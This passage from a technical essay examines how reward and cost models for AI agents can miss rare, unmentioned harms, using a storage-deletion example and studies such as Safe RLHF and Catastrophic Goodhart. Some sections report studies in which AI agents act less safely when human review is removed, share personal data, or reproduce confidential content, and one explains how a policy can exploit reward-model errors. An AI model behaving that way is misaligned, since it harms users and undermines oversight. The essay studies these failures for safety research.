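$$P(w \mid u, H) \propto P(u \mid w, H)\,P(w).$$

Here $w$ is the list of feature values. The listener can learn about features the guide did not mention. Suppose a guide who wants to help on many future trips says only that spotted mushrooms are tasty. The listener can infer that blue ones are probably not deadly, because a warning about them would have been more useful.

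What a listener can infer from silence about a harm depends on the speaker's horizon, meaning how far ahead the speaker is thinking. When the simulated guide cared only about the current patch and the listener assumed a longer horizon, the listener did worse than one who took the words literally. Listeners who treated the horizon as unknown avoided this problem but drew more cautious conclusions. A reviewer who comments on a single storage log probably has a short horizon, so a developer should not assume the comment covers everything that matters for future jobs.

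The inference also depends on the guide knowing the true values. If the guide has false beliefs, the listener recovers those beliefs instead. For a rare harm this sets a limit that no amount of goodwill can lift. Let $k$ be the probability that a reviewer has thought of the harm and $r$ the probability that a reviewer who has thought of it mentions it. Then

$$m = k\,r \le k.$$

If only one reviewer in 20 has considered that a folder might hold the only copy, at most 5% can mention that risk, however helpful the reviewers are.

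People who know of a danger often pass it on. In *Language and Experience*, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) had people work out the rules of simple video games by playing them and then write advice for future players. Players mentioned how to lose in 74% of the messages and how to win in 64%. In four of the games, warnings reduced deaths among the players who received them by 37% to 67% on average, counting both people and the researchers' computer players. These results are evidence against the sweeping claim that people leave out harms.

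However, these players had often just lost a life to the danger they described, and the instructions asked them to help someone who had never played. Even so, in one of the games they often left out important rules they had discovered. Also, 74% is the share of messages that contained any information about losing, so the mention rate for a particular danger may be lower.

Colas and colleagues' computer player interprets advice much as the mushroom listener does. It considers many possible sets of rules and uses a language model to estimate how likely a person who believed each set would be to write the message. In principle, a message that leaves out a deadly object therefore counts against rules that make the object deadly. But the advice reflects only what its writer believed. One writer wrongly warned that green blocks were dangerous. The person and the computer player who received this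 advice avoided the blocks for the first three rounds, so they had little chance to discover the error. Other players touched the blocks about five times in those rounds. An agent that wrongly believes an action is safe would keep taking it, but if the harm is rare, it could take just as long to discover the error.

### Treating undescribed features as irrelevant

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) use the inference from silence to create training data. They ask people which of two mushrooms they prefer and which features matter to the choice. They treat every unnamed feature as irrelevant to that choice, and create new comparisons by swapping the two mushrooms' values on one or more of the unnamed features while keeping the preference the same. If two mushrooms differ in six features and the person names one, a single answer yields up to 31 new comparisons.

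In simulations and in a study with 36 people, reward models trained this way became accurate with far fewer labelled examples than models trained on comparisons alone, especially when only one feature mattered. But the conditions were ideal for the inference. The researchers gave each participant the list of feature values and taught them to calculate every mushroom's score, so a participant who left out a feature usually had a good reason.

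The same procedure could go wrong with storage jobs. Suppose job A ran fast and deleted files that had another copy, while job B ran slowly and deleted the only copy. A reviewer who doesn't know which files had another copy prefers A "because it was faster". The procedure then adds a comparison in which a fast job that deletes the only copy ranks above a slow job that deletes files with another copy.

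The effect on the score is easy to work out. Let $s$ be the weight that the reward model gives to speed and $b$ the weight it gives to having another copy. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, training on the original pair and the swapped pair maximises

$$\sigma(s+b)\,\sigma(s-b).$$

For any fixed $s$, this is largest at $b = 0$. The original comparison alone would have raised $b$ slightly, because the better-protected job happened to be faster, but the swapped comparison cancels that increase. The procedure therefore treats the reviewer's ignorance as evidence that copies don't matter.

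Peng and colleagues considered two versions of the swap and chose the more cautious one, which uses only values that appear in the pair. If both storage jobs had another copy, this version would exchange two identical values and do no harm. The bolder version treats an unnamed feature as irrelevant everywhere and fills in every possible value. Even though no reviewer had seen a job that destroyed the only copy, it would create comparisons that include such jobs and label the difference as unimportant.

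### Unmentioned as unlabelled

An alternative is to draw no conclusion about an individual case from a reviewer's silence. Positive-unlabelled learning is a family of methods for data in which some cases are labelled positive and the rest have no label. A job is positive if a reviewer flagged it as dangerous. Any other job is unlabelled and may be safe or dangerous. These methods then estimate how many of the unlabelled jobs are dangerous.

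The usual way to do this is to assume a constant labelling rate, meaning that every dangerous job has the same chance $c$ of being flagged, whatever it looks like. The flagged jobs are then a fair sample of all dangerous jobs, so a model can learn from them what the hidden ones look like. The number of dangerous jobs is also easy to calculate, since it is the number of flagged jobs divided by $c$. If reviewers flag 100 of 100,000 jobs and the labelling rate is 5%, there are 2,000 dangerous jobs, of which 1,900 are unlabelled. Dangerous jobs therefore make up 1.9% of the unlabelled pile, the same figure that Bayes' theorem gave for one silent judge.

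The assumption fails if reviewers mention severe harms at a different rate from mild ones. Suppose 1,800 of the 2,000 dangerous jobs put only old drafts at risk, and reviewers notice this risk fairly often. The other 200 put customer records at risk in obscurely named folders.

| What is at risk | Dangerous jobs | Mention rate | Jobs flagged | Estimate with a constant rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
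| Old drafts | 1,800 | 5.5% | 99 | 1,980 |
| Customer records | 200 | 0.5% | 1 | 20 |

The total is correct, but the estimate for the severe harm is too low by a factor of ten. The same calculation could also overestimate the harm. If customer records were so obviously valuable that reviewers flagged half of the jobs that threatened them, it would estimate 2,000 such jobs instead of the actual 200. Developers could use a separate rate for each kind of harm if they knew the rates. But if reviewers never mention a harm, dividing zero mentions by any rate still gives zero, and the model has no example to learn from.

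### Findings missing from chest X-ray reports

In radiology, a second expert can check a report for omissions by looking at the same image. Reports often leave out findings that are visible but were not the reason for the X-ray. Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, had two radiologists label 332 images and compared their labels with the original reports. A finding counted as present if either radiologist thought it at least probable.

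| Finding | Present in the image | Missing from the report | Mention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs | 142 | 16 | 89% |
| Partly collapsed lung | 55 | 21 | 62% |
| Enlarged heart | 32 | 14 | 56% |

Some of the apparent omissions may be disagreements between radiologists, since one positive reading was enough to count a finding as present. But a high mention rate alone doesn't make it safe to assume that an unmentioned finding is absent. Of the reports that didn't mention fluid, 20% belonged to images that showed it. For an enlarged heart, the equivalent figure was 7%. Fluid had the higher mention rate, but it was also much more common in this sample, partly because the researchers had selected patients with it in mind.

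The researchers then trained models that write X-ray reports. They had another language model rewrite a report from the model in two versions, one that mentions a finding and one that leaves it out. They then used the Bradley-Terry formula to adjust the report-writing model to favour one version. The usual rule is to favour the version that mentions the finding if the radiologist's report contains it, and the other version if it doesn't. When a radiologist has left out a real finding, the model learns to leave it out too.

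Their correction changes how training adds up errors. Let $\alpha$ be the share of images that truly show the finding. Let $R_p^{+}$ be the average error on those images if the right answer is to mention the finding, and $R_p^{-}$ the average error on the same images if the right answer is to omit it. Let $R_X^{-}$ be the average error over all images if the right answer is always to omit it. Training minimises

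$$R = \alpha R_p^{+} + \big(R_X^{-} - \alpha R_p^{-}\big).$$

The term $R_X^{-}$ is computed as if the finding were absent from every image, but a share $\alpha$ of them show it. Subtracting $\alpha R_p^{-}$ removes the contribution of those images and leaves that of the images without the finding. Nobody knows which unlabelled images show the finding, but if the labelling rate is constant, the images with a mention are a representative sample of all images that show it, so they can be used to estimate both $R_p^{+}$ and $R_p^{-}$.

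In a controlled test, the researchers took images with confirmed labels and randomly deleted the mention of the finding from 10%, 20% or 30% of the positive reports. The table shows the share of real findings that the trained models reported.

| Mentions deleted | Fluid, silence as absence | Fluid, corrected | Enlarged heart, silence as absence | Enlarged heart, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 76% | 77% | 80% |
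| 10% | 73% | 77% | 79% | 79% |
| 20% | 69% | 76% | 75% | 81% |
| 30% | 73% | 76% | 68% | 78% |

The corrected models kept detecting findings at about the same rate, while the others got worse, though not steadily. However, the test was designed so that the method's assumptions held. The researchers made the deletions at random, which kept the labelling rate constant, and they supplied the true value of $\alpha$.

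Another experiment used a general method for noisy labels, which gives less weight to examples that the model rates as very unlikely. With 30% of mentions deleted, a model trained this way reported only 63% of cases of fluid. Such a method can be risky for rare harms, because the model may also rate a correct warning about a rare event as very unlikely.

On real reports, imitating the radiologists made the models worse at detection. For three models tested on images from Stanford, the share of the three findings they reported fell from 73–85% to about 65%. Training on pairs of edited reports raised it to 77–83%. The correction added another 1 to 2 percentage points, but it also made the models 1 to 3 points worse at leaving out absent findings.

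Kobayashi and colleagues then checked the constant-rate assumption on 500 images that five other radiologists labelled. They compared images whose reports mentioned a finding with images whose reports missed it. For fluid and collapsed lung, they could not detect a difference between the two groups. For an enlarged heart, the groups differed, so the images with a mention did not represent all images with that finding. Training with the correction recovered no more missed cases of enlarged heart than training without it. The researchers caution that the sample is too small to establish consistent gains.

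The correction also needs a good estimate of $\alpha$. In the controlled test with 20% of mentions deleted, the true value was 0.5. A guess of 0.4 removed all of the correction's benefit, while a guess of 0.6 raised detection of fluid from 76% to 81% and lowered accuracy on images without fluid by 2 points. The study gives inconsistent advice on which way to err, since the main text says a low guess is safe and the appendix says a slightly high one is better. For a severe harm, a high guess seems the better mistake, as long as false alarms do little harm.

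For rare catastrophes, however, the necessary precision may be unattainable. The researchers tested errors in $\alpha$ on real reports by shifting it by 0.03 in either direction. For an event that occurs once in 50,000 jobs, that error is 1,500 times the true value. Radiologists can also see the finding in the image, whereas a storage log may not show whether another copy exists. In that case, a model that receives only the log cannot learn to tell dangerous jobs from safe ones, however well the method corrects for silence.

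The underlying danger is easier to count than the catastrophe. In the storage example, 2% of jobs involve a folder with no other copy. If administrators rechecked 1,000 jobs against the backup records, they could expect to find about 20 such folders and count how many the original reviewers had mentioned. Twenty cases would give only a rough estimate of the mention rate, but enough to distinguish a rate near 90% from one near 5%.

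## How a cost model scores harms missing from its training data

The third premise is that training gives little or no weight to outcomes that the data omit or label only coarsely. For omitted outcomes, this is exactly true of the simplest kind of cost model, but less certain for the large networks that developers use.

### A feature that never appears

Suppose a cost model receives a list of features for each storage job, such as how many files it deletes, how long it takes, and whether it destroys the only copy of something. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

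$$c(a) = \sum_j w_j\, x_j(a).$$

Here $x_j(a)$ is the value of feature $j$ for job $a$, and $w_j$ is its weight. If a judge calls job $A$ more harmful than job $B$, training under the Bradley-Terry formula minimises the error $L = -\ln \sigma(c(A) - c(B))$. The pull of this comparison on the weight of feature $k$ is

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = \big(1 - \sigma(c(A) - c(B))\big)\,\big(x_k(A) - x_k(B)\big).$$

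Let feature $k$ be "destroys the only copy". If no job in the data does this, $x_k$ is zero for both jobs in every pair, so the pull on its weight is also zero. The pairs therefore don't move the weight from its initial value, which is usually zero or a small random number. Most training also includes regularisation, a penalty on large weights, which shrinks this weight towards zero because there is no opposing pull from the data.

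The model therefore gives a job that destroys the only copy the same cost as an identical job with a backup. Adding more uneventful comparisons would not change this, and neither would adding pairs in which both jobs destroyed records, because the formula uses only the difference between the two jobs. The harm's weight is zero because of the starting point and the regularisation, so it is not evidence that the harm is small. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats such a weight as unknown instead.

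### What changes in a deep network

A deep network reads the text of a log and forms its own internal features, so training on one case also changes the scores of others. For a small training step on case $x$, the change in the score of another case $x'$ is roughly proportional to

$$K(x', x) = \nabla_\theta c(x') \cdot \nabla_\theta c(x),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the network's weights. This quantity is large when the network processes the two cases in similar ways. A log that ends in destroyed records shares most of its words with other logs, so its score moves with theirs even if the network never trains on it.

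A deep network's cost estimate for an unseen catastrophe depends on which training cases the catastrophe resembles. Suppose the data include a few jobs that reviewers flagged for wiping a live database, along with thousands of approved deletions that differ from the unseen case only in the name of a folder. The flagged jobs raise the estimate and the approved deletions lower it, so the network can give the catastrophe a suitably high cost or the low cost of a routine deletion.

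### Costs computed from written constraints

Some systems calculate cost directly from what people write. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020) placed an agent on a grid with patches of lava, water and grass. The agent collected objects for reward while obeying a written constraint, such as "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass." A network called the constraint interpreter took the text and the agent's surroundings as input, marked each visible cell as forbidden or allowed, and predicted how many violations the text permitted. A second network chose the agent's moves.

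Entering a forbidden cell had a cost of 1, and entering any other cell had a cost of 0. If the constraint mentioned only water, the agent could walk through lava at a cost of 0. One constraint in the collection contains the warning that lava "hurts a lot" and permits up to five visits, but entering forbidden lava had the same cost as entering forbidden grass.

Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, used pretrained language models for the interpretation. One model shortens the constraint and removes ambiguity. A set of templates turns the agent's situation into a sentence. A second model converts both texts into vectors, $h_c$ for the constraint and $h_o$ for the situation, and the cost is

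$$\hat c = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \cos(h_c, h_o) > T,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The cosine measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction, and $T$ is a threshold that the designers choose. The formula uses the language models only to check whether the situation resembles the constraint, even though the models may contain much more information about danger. Lou and colleagues also trained the second model to separate constraints that prohibit different things, which makes the matching more precise but reduces the chance that a rule about payroll files will also protect customer records. The templates can also omit details needed to detect a harm. For example, a sentence that doesn't mention whether another copy exists cannot match a rule about copies.

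*From Text to Trajectory* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) extended the matching to sequences of actions, so that a constraint can forbid driving after drinking wine. If the sequence so far matches the constraint closely enough, the cost is 1. Otherwise, the system gives the latest step a cost between 0 and 1, depending on how much it contributes to violating the constraint. Drinking the wine can therefore have a cost before the agent drives. Agents trained on these costs violated constraints less often than agents that received a cost only when they violated one. But the system also estimates the smaller costs from the stated constraint, so they do not measure dangers that the constraint doesn't mention.

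In systems like these, raising the weight on safety does not help prevent an unmentioned harm. Lou and colleagues train the agent to maximise its reward minus $\alpha$ times its cost, so if destroying customer records has a cost of zero, the penalty is zero for every value of $\alpha$. They criticise hand-written cost functions because the designer has to know every harmful object in advance. Constraints in ordinary language are easier to write, but the person writing them still has to think of each harm.

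A cost model can use a written constraint to penalize an event that has never happened. Yang and colleagues tested their agent on constraint texts it had not seen in training. Dong and colleagues moved their system to a new grid with different hazards, without retraining it, and the agents still broke the rules about as rarely as agents trained on the true cost. In these systems, whether the text covers a catastrophe matters more than whether the agent has experienced it.

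### Reward models trained on critiques and comments

Newer methods learn from what reviewers write about finished work. Some reward a model for matching the reviewers, which may include rewarding it for leaving out what they left out.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained reward models that write a critique of two answers and then choose the better one. Developers usually reward such a model only for choosing the answer that people preferred. With only two options, it can often choose correctly for bad reasons. Among the cases in which each model chose correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique in 26% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 34%.

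Wang and colleagues therefore added a bonus for critiques that resemble the human reviewer's. Another language model extracts the core points from both critiques and counts the matches. If the human made $h$ points, the model made $g$, and $m$ of them match, the similarity is

$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{h+g}.$$

The reward model receives the bonus if its choice is correct and $F_1$ is above 0.5. Suppose a reviewer made two points about a pair of storage logs, one about speed and one about the summary's clarity. The table shows what happens if the reward model adds a warning about a missing backup and the extracting model counts it as a core point.

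| Reviewer's points matched | Adds the backup warning | $F_1$ | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | No | 1.00 | Yes |
| 2 of 2 | Yes | 0.80 | Yes |
| 1 of 2 | No | 0.67 | Yes |
| 1 of 2 | Yes | 0.50 | No |

The method therefore does not penalise the reward model for some warnings that the reviewer left out, but it never rewards them, and in borderline cases it does penalise them. The rule for which option the model chooses is stricter. If the reviewer preferred direct deletion and the reward model prefers archiving because of the backup, the model receives neither the bonus nor the basic reward, however good its reason.

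Wang and colleagues penalised extra points because their first score, which measured only how many of the reviewer's points a critique covered, worked poorly in training. In a small check on 49 examples, a version of that score was the most accurate way to identify sound critiques. But a model trained on it learned to produce far too many criticisms, and its benchmark performance fell. The scoring model cannot distinguish a valuable warning from padding using the reviewer's text alone.

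The reviewers' omissions can also affect comparisons that have no human critique. Only about 36,000 of the 164,000 training comparisons had one. For the rest, a second network trained on those 36,000 predicted the bonus. If the reviewers never mentioned backups in their critiques, the second network had no examples from which to learn that warnings about backups deserve a bonus.

Even so, human critiques made these models more critical overall. A model trained with them used words such as "unusable" and "incorrect" more often than one trained only on choices, and used general praise such as "comprehensive" less often. This may help with faults that reviewers do notice.

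*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) turns reviewers' margin comments on documents into a rubric. A language model drafts the rubric, uses it to predict what the reviewer wrote about each passage, and revises it after seeing where the predictions were wrong. Another model scores each prediction from 0 to 10 based on whether it raises the same concern as the reviewer, in similar detail and without unrelated criticism.

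The procedure uses only passages that a reviewer commented on. This avoids the mistake of treating silence about the other passages as approval, but the procedure cannot learn from those passages. If a reviewer comments on the summary of a storage log but not on the line that deletes the folder, the procedure never uses the deletion. Within a passage with a comment, a prediction loses points for raising a danger the comment doesn't mention.

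The method recovers much of what reviewers express. Across nine tasks, the average score rose from 2.90 without a rubric to 4.93 with the revised one. For research proposals, the rubric grew from five criteria to nine, with new ones on feasibility and unclear wording. In six of the tasks, the researchers compared the learned rubrics with expert ones and found that revision improved coverage on average. But they had written the comments for those tasks from the expert rubrics, so the comparison tests only whether the method can recover the criteria behind the comments. It cannot show whether the method would find a danger that no reviewer had in mind.

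A critic's omission can do more damage if a system imitates whatever the critic accepts. In *Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an expert language model reviews every step of a weaker agent's work. When the expert judges a step wrong, it writes a critique and a better action, and the agent learns to produce both. The agent also learns to repeat the steps the expert judges right, though with a tenth of the weight. So if the expert overlooks a dangerous deletion, the agent learns to repeat it.

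The critic normally received information hidden from the agent, such as the correct actions and the criteria for success. Without this information for the critic, the trained agents' completion rate on customer service tasks fell by 7.5 percentage points on average. Removing the critic's detailed instructions about what to look for, including irreversible changes, lowered the rate by less than 3 points. Telling a critic which folders have no other copy may therefore help more than telling it to watch for irreversible deletions. However, the experiment measured ordinary task success and did not count rare harms.

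### What pretrained models already contain

A serious objection to the argument from missing data is that developers seldom train a cost model from scratch. They usually start with a language model pretrained on much of the web and replace its last layer with one that outputs a number, as Wang and colleagues did for the network that predicts their bonus. The pretrained model has already processed many accounts of lost data and ruined companies, and leaving such harms out of the feedback does not erase what it learned from them.

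The linear formula can express the objection if pretrained features replace the hand-made ones:

$$c(x) = v \cdot \phi(x).$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the pretrained network's internal representation of case $x$, and $v$ contains the weights of the new last layer. Suppose the feedback covers only common harms, such as insults and leaked passwords. If the network represents these harms partly through a shared feature, such as "this seriously hurts people", training will give that feature a high cost. A description of destroyed customer records would also activate the feature and receive a high cost, although no judge mentioned that harm, because the harm has no separate weight that could remain at zero.

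This seems right, and it makes an estimated cost of exactly zero unlikely when the text clearly describes the catastrophe. But a storage log may give only the folder's name, and further training on approved deletions can lower the estimated cost of everything that resembles them. Even a high estimate may not be enough. In the storage example, the agent will archive only if the estimated loss is at least 250,000 units, which is 50,000 times the saving from one direct deletion.

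The information also has to affect the decision. Two recent studies of AI agents examine this step, though neither tested cost models. In *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), 20 models took over tasks at a point where something could go wrong. In one example, a user asks the agent to shut down a computer at midnight, and the researchers change what is running on it from video-editing software to an intensive-care monitor. Each model wrote a thought and then chose an action. A panel of AI judges separately graded whether the thought recognised the risk and whether the action was safe.

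Models usually acted more safely when their written thoughts treated the risk as a reason for concern, but recognizing the risk did not guarantee a safe action. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an older and smaller model, still acted unsafely about half the time after spelling out the possible consequences. Unsafe actions most commonly occurred when the model wrote nothing about the risk and did what the user had asked.

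That result could mean the models lacked the relevant knowledge, or that they had it but did not apply it. Shang and colleagues measured only what the models wrote. Their recognition grades were also the least reliable part of the study, since the AI judges agreed with people on 68% of the cases they could settle.

The leading models acted unsafely in 5% to 7% of cases where they could complete the task safely, compared with 27% to 40% where every way of carrying out the request was dangerous. This is mildly encouraging for the storage agent, which can archive before it deletes. But the models' behavior also changed with circumstances that did not affect the harm. When the researchers removed the chance for someone to review an action before it took effect, 45 of 86 previously safe responses became unsafe. In one case, models that had withheld customers' personal data shared it when the user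 approved the sharing in advance and became unavailable.

In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can tell when not to act. They wrote 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differed in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and refuse or ask for clarification in the other. Across 17 models, agents correctly handled 81% of the tasks where they should act, but only 59% of those where they should not. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs.

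In some tasks, the reason to stop appeared only while the agent was working. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent had already received the decisive information from a tool and went ahead anyway. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. GPT-5.4 read out a label marking a document as confidential and then reproduced the protected content.

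The agents were no more careful when an action would change something. They correctly held back in 58.5% of tasks that involved actions such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information. Even if a model can explain that deletions are hard to undo, that did not make it more likely to hold back in these tests. Models released since the study may do better.

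A cost model has an easier job than these agents in one respect, because it only has to assess harm and does not also have to fulfill a user's request. An AI judge asked directly "could this destroy the only copy?" would probably do better than an agent in the middle of a job. But a cost model that outputs a single number is not asked that question unless its designers include it, and the flawed critiques that Wang and colleagues found show that a judge's reasons, too, can fail to match its verdict. The objection therefore refutes the claim that an unmentioned catastrophe must receive a score near zero, but it does not establish that the score will be high enough.

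### Why a rare harm may not stay rare

The probability of a harm in the feedback data depends on the system that produced the data. Training then changes that system. Developers often limit the change with a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's choices have moved from the original model's. If the policy maximises its average score $r$ minus $\beta$ times this divergence, the best policy is

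$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model's policy.

Suppose the original model deletes directly in 1% of storage jobs and archives in the rest. The learned score omits the danger and is 1 higher for direct deletion than for archiving. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of direct deletion by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so the agent deletes directly in 99.6% of jobs. The original model already did this, but training made it about 100 times as common.

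The danger grows if the agent also comes to prefer folders that have no other copy. These folders might be large and neglected, so clearing them might earn a higher score. As before, 2% of jobs involve such a folder, and one in 1,000 direct deletions from these folders destroys customer records.

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe per job | Expected loss per job |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes directly in 1% of jobs | 1 in 5,000,000 | 0.2 |
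| Deletes directly in every job | 1 in 50,000 | 20 |
| Deletes directly and only from folders with no other copy | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |

A developer who collected feedback only from the original model would have learned from jobs in which the catastrophe was 5,000 times rarer than under the last policy. Wang and colleagues observed a milder version of this problem. The network that predicted their bonus became less accurate during training if they left it fixed, because the critiques it scored kept changing. It stayed accurate when they updated it on new critiques.

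Updating could also help with rare harms, because a harm that becomes more common is easier to find. Ten thousand reviews of the last policy would include about ten destroyed databases, but the same number would probably include none if the rate were one in 50,000.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

The KL penalty is meant to keep a policy from moving too far into cases that its reward model scores inaccurately. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that whether the penalty works depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target.

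An error is light-tailed if the chance of an error larger than $t$ falls at least exponentially as $t$ grows. It is heavy-tailed if the chance falls more slowly. A simple example shows why this matters. Let $q$ be the probability that the original model produces an output whose score is too high by more than $t$. A new policy behaves exactly like the original, except that with probability $\delta$ it deliberately produces one of these outputs. Its average score rises by roughly $\delta t$ or more, while its KL divergence from the original is at most

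$$\delta \ln \frac{1}{q}.$$

If $t = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $\delta = 1/1{,}000$, the average score rises by about 1,000. The divergence is at most 0.028 if the tail is heavy, with $q = 1/t^2$. For a light tail, with $q = e^{-t}$, the same formula allows a divergence of up to 1,000, and no other policy could achieve such a rise with a small divergence. So when errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can get an enormous score while behaving almost exactly like the original model and being no more useful.

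In the paper, "catastrophic" means that the score rises without limit while the true value of the policy's behaviour is no higher than before training. It does not refer to a disaster in the world. Kwa and colleagues also show that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, weakening the penalty leads to policies of greater true value. They measured several existing reward models and found scores consistent with light tails, but warned that future reward models might differ, since heavy-tailed quantities are common in the real world.

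The measurement is reassuring about the risk that reward models might give absurdly high scores to a few strange outputs, but it is much weaker evidence about missing harms. If a model assigns zero harm to the destruction of customer records, its error is as large as the loss, so the error depends on the true value. The scores would also look normal, because a log recording the deletion of the only copy would score about the same as one recording any other successful deletion.

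## Why preference data shows which harm is worse but not by how much

The third premise also covers harms that appear in the training data but that judges label only coarsely. From such data, a cost model can learn that destroying customer records is worse than losing a week's drafts, but ordinary comparisons don't show whether it is twice as bad or ten thousand times as bad. The size of the difference matters for the storage agent, because it deletes directly if its cost model understates the loss by more than a factor of four.

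### How agreement becomes a score

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between two scores depends only on how often judges agree about which output is worse. If a share $p$ of them pick the same one, the gap is

$$c(A) - c(B) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Suppose judges compare three storage jobs that lost something with a job that archived everything.

| What the job lost | True loss | Judges who call it worse | Score gap |
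|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary files | 10 | 90% | 2.2 |
| A week's drafts | 1,000 | 99% | 4.6 |
| Customer records | 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 6.9 |

The largest loss is 100,000 times the smallest, but its score gap is only about three times the gap for the smallest. For the gaps to be proportional to the losses, the largest gap would have to be about 220,000. The chance of a single judge disagreeing would then have about 95,000 zeros after the decimal point, which is too small for any dataset to confirm.

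If every judge agrees, the formula gives no finite gap. Training pushes the scores apart until regularisation stops it, so the gap depends on the number of comparisons. With a penalty of half the squared gap, for example, 10 unanimous comparisons produce a gap of 1.6 and 1,000 produce a gap of 5.2. A harm that reviewers rarely see can therefore get a lower score than a common one, even if nobody doubts that it is bad.

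Adding intermediate cases helps somewhat. If customer records are five steps above temporary files, each step is a tenfold increase in loss, and judges pick the worse case at each step 90% of the time, the steps add up to a score gap of 11. The score would then follow the logarithm of the loss, and a developer could convert it back. But the comparisons would look the same if each step only doubled the loss, which would make losing the records 32 times as bad as losing the temporary files instead of 100,000 times. The developer therefore needs another source for the size of a step.

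An agent that treats these scores as losses will choose badly. If 90% of judges prefer the faster of two otherwise identical jobs, the faster job scores 2.2 better. A one in 50,000 chance of a harm scored at 6.9 adds an expected loss of only about 0.00014, so the agent will accept that risk to finish faster.

### The cost loss in *Safe RLHF*

The crowdworkers in *Safe RLHF* gave more than comparisons, since they also marked each answer safe or unsafe. For a pair in which $y_w$ is the more harmful answer and $y_l$ the less harmful one, Dai and colleagues train the cost model $C$ to minimise

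$$-\ln\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big)\;-\;\ln\sigma\big(s_w\,C(y_w)\big)\;-\;\ln\sigma\big(s_l\,C(y_l)\big).$$

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry error. In the other two terms, $s$ is +1 for an answer marked harmful and −1 for one marked harmless. These two terms push the scores of harmful answers above zero and the scores of harmless ones below it.

Dai and colleagues show that the label terms are comparisons too. They imagine an answer $y_0$ on the boundary between safe and unsafe, with a cost of zero. The probability that a judge finds $y$ more harmful than $y_0$ is then $\sigma(C(y)-0)$, which is the label term for a harmful answer. The labels therefore fix the zero point, which ordinary comparisons leave arbitrary, but not how far above zero a harmful answer should be.

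A "harmful" label raises the predicted cost $C$ in proportion to $1-\sigma(C)$. This factor is 0.1 when the cost is 2.2 and 0.001 when the cost is 6.9, so the label has almost no further effect once the model assigns a high probability of harm. Suppose one log shows lost drafts and another shows destroyed customer records. Crowdworkers mark both harmful and rank the second as worse. The two label terms and the ranking term in the loss would be identical whether the records were worth 2,000 units or 200 million.

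The next stage trains the policy on these compressed costs. Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero, but found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. Suppose 49,999 routine jobs have a cost of −2.2 each and one job that destroys customer records has a cost of 6.9. The average is −2.1998, well below a limit of zero. If the destructive job had a cost of 1,000,000 instead, the average would be 17.8 and the policy would violate the limit.

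If the average does exceed the limit, training raises a multiplier $\lambda$ on the cost. A larger $\lambda$ makes the policy more cautious overall, but it multiplies every cost by the same amount, so a catastrophe still counts only about three times as much as a nuisance.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object that the comparisons can outweigh the labels. Five answers to a prompt have five labels but form ten pairs, and a harmless answer might receive a positive cost because judges found the others even safer. However, the loss that Dai and colleagues print includes two label terms for each comparison, so the number of label terms grows with the number of comparisons. The evidence from individual scores is more persuasive. When a novelist asked how a character could realistically pick a lock, one answer advised calling a locksmith, and the *Safe RLHF*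 cost model scored it as unsafe. Pandit and colleagues attribute such errors to the model's sensitivity to keywords.

One approach replaces the cost model with a classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels. This may reduce false alarms, but the classifier's output, a number between 0 and 1, measures its confidence that an answer is unsafe, so an answer that is clearly a nuisance and one that is clearly catastrophic both score close to 1.

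### Recording three levels of severity

An obvious remedy is to ask judges how severe each harm is. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) did this for 265,000 question-and-answer pairs, which people and GPT-4 labelled together.

| Level | Impact | Response needed | Example (privacy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight discomfort or limited social effect, no law broken | Simple personal measures | Revealing a friend's contact details |
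| Moderate | Noticeable damage to individuals, possibly death | Government or professional help | Disclosing health or financial records |
| Severe | Very serious and far-reaching harm to groups | National or international resources | Leaking millions of people's records |

Because the researchers had language models write prompts at all three levels, the mix in the data doesn't show how often such harms occur.

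Even these levels are broad. The severe level for public health includes both serious illness among the residents of a large city and the release of a virus that causes a global pandemic. An accident that killed someone and the loss of a small company's only customer records would probably both count as moderate.

The severity levels do not enter the cost model's training loss. Ji and colleagues use the same +1 and −1 labels as *Safe RLHF*, so severity can affect the cost model only through which of two answers a judge ranks as more harmful. This influence may be substantial. When people graded answers for safety, the cost scores followed their grades, and a score of zero fell near the boundary between safe and unsafe. The scores therefore contain some information about severity, but they need not rise in proportion to it.

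Ji and colleagues used the severity levels to train a separate moderation model, which flags unsafe content.

| Level | Share of true cases found (recall) | Share of flagged cases that were correct (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 47% | 52% |
| Moderate | 85% | 77% |
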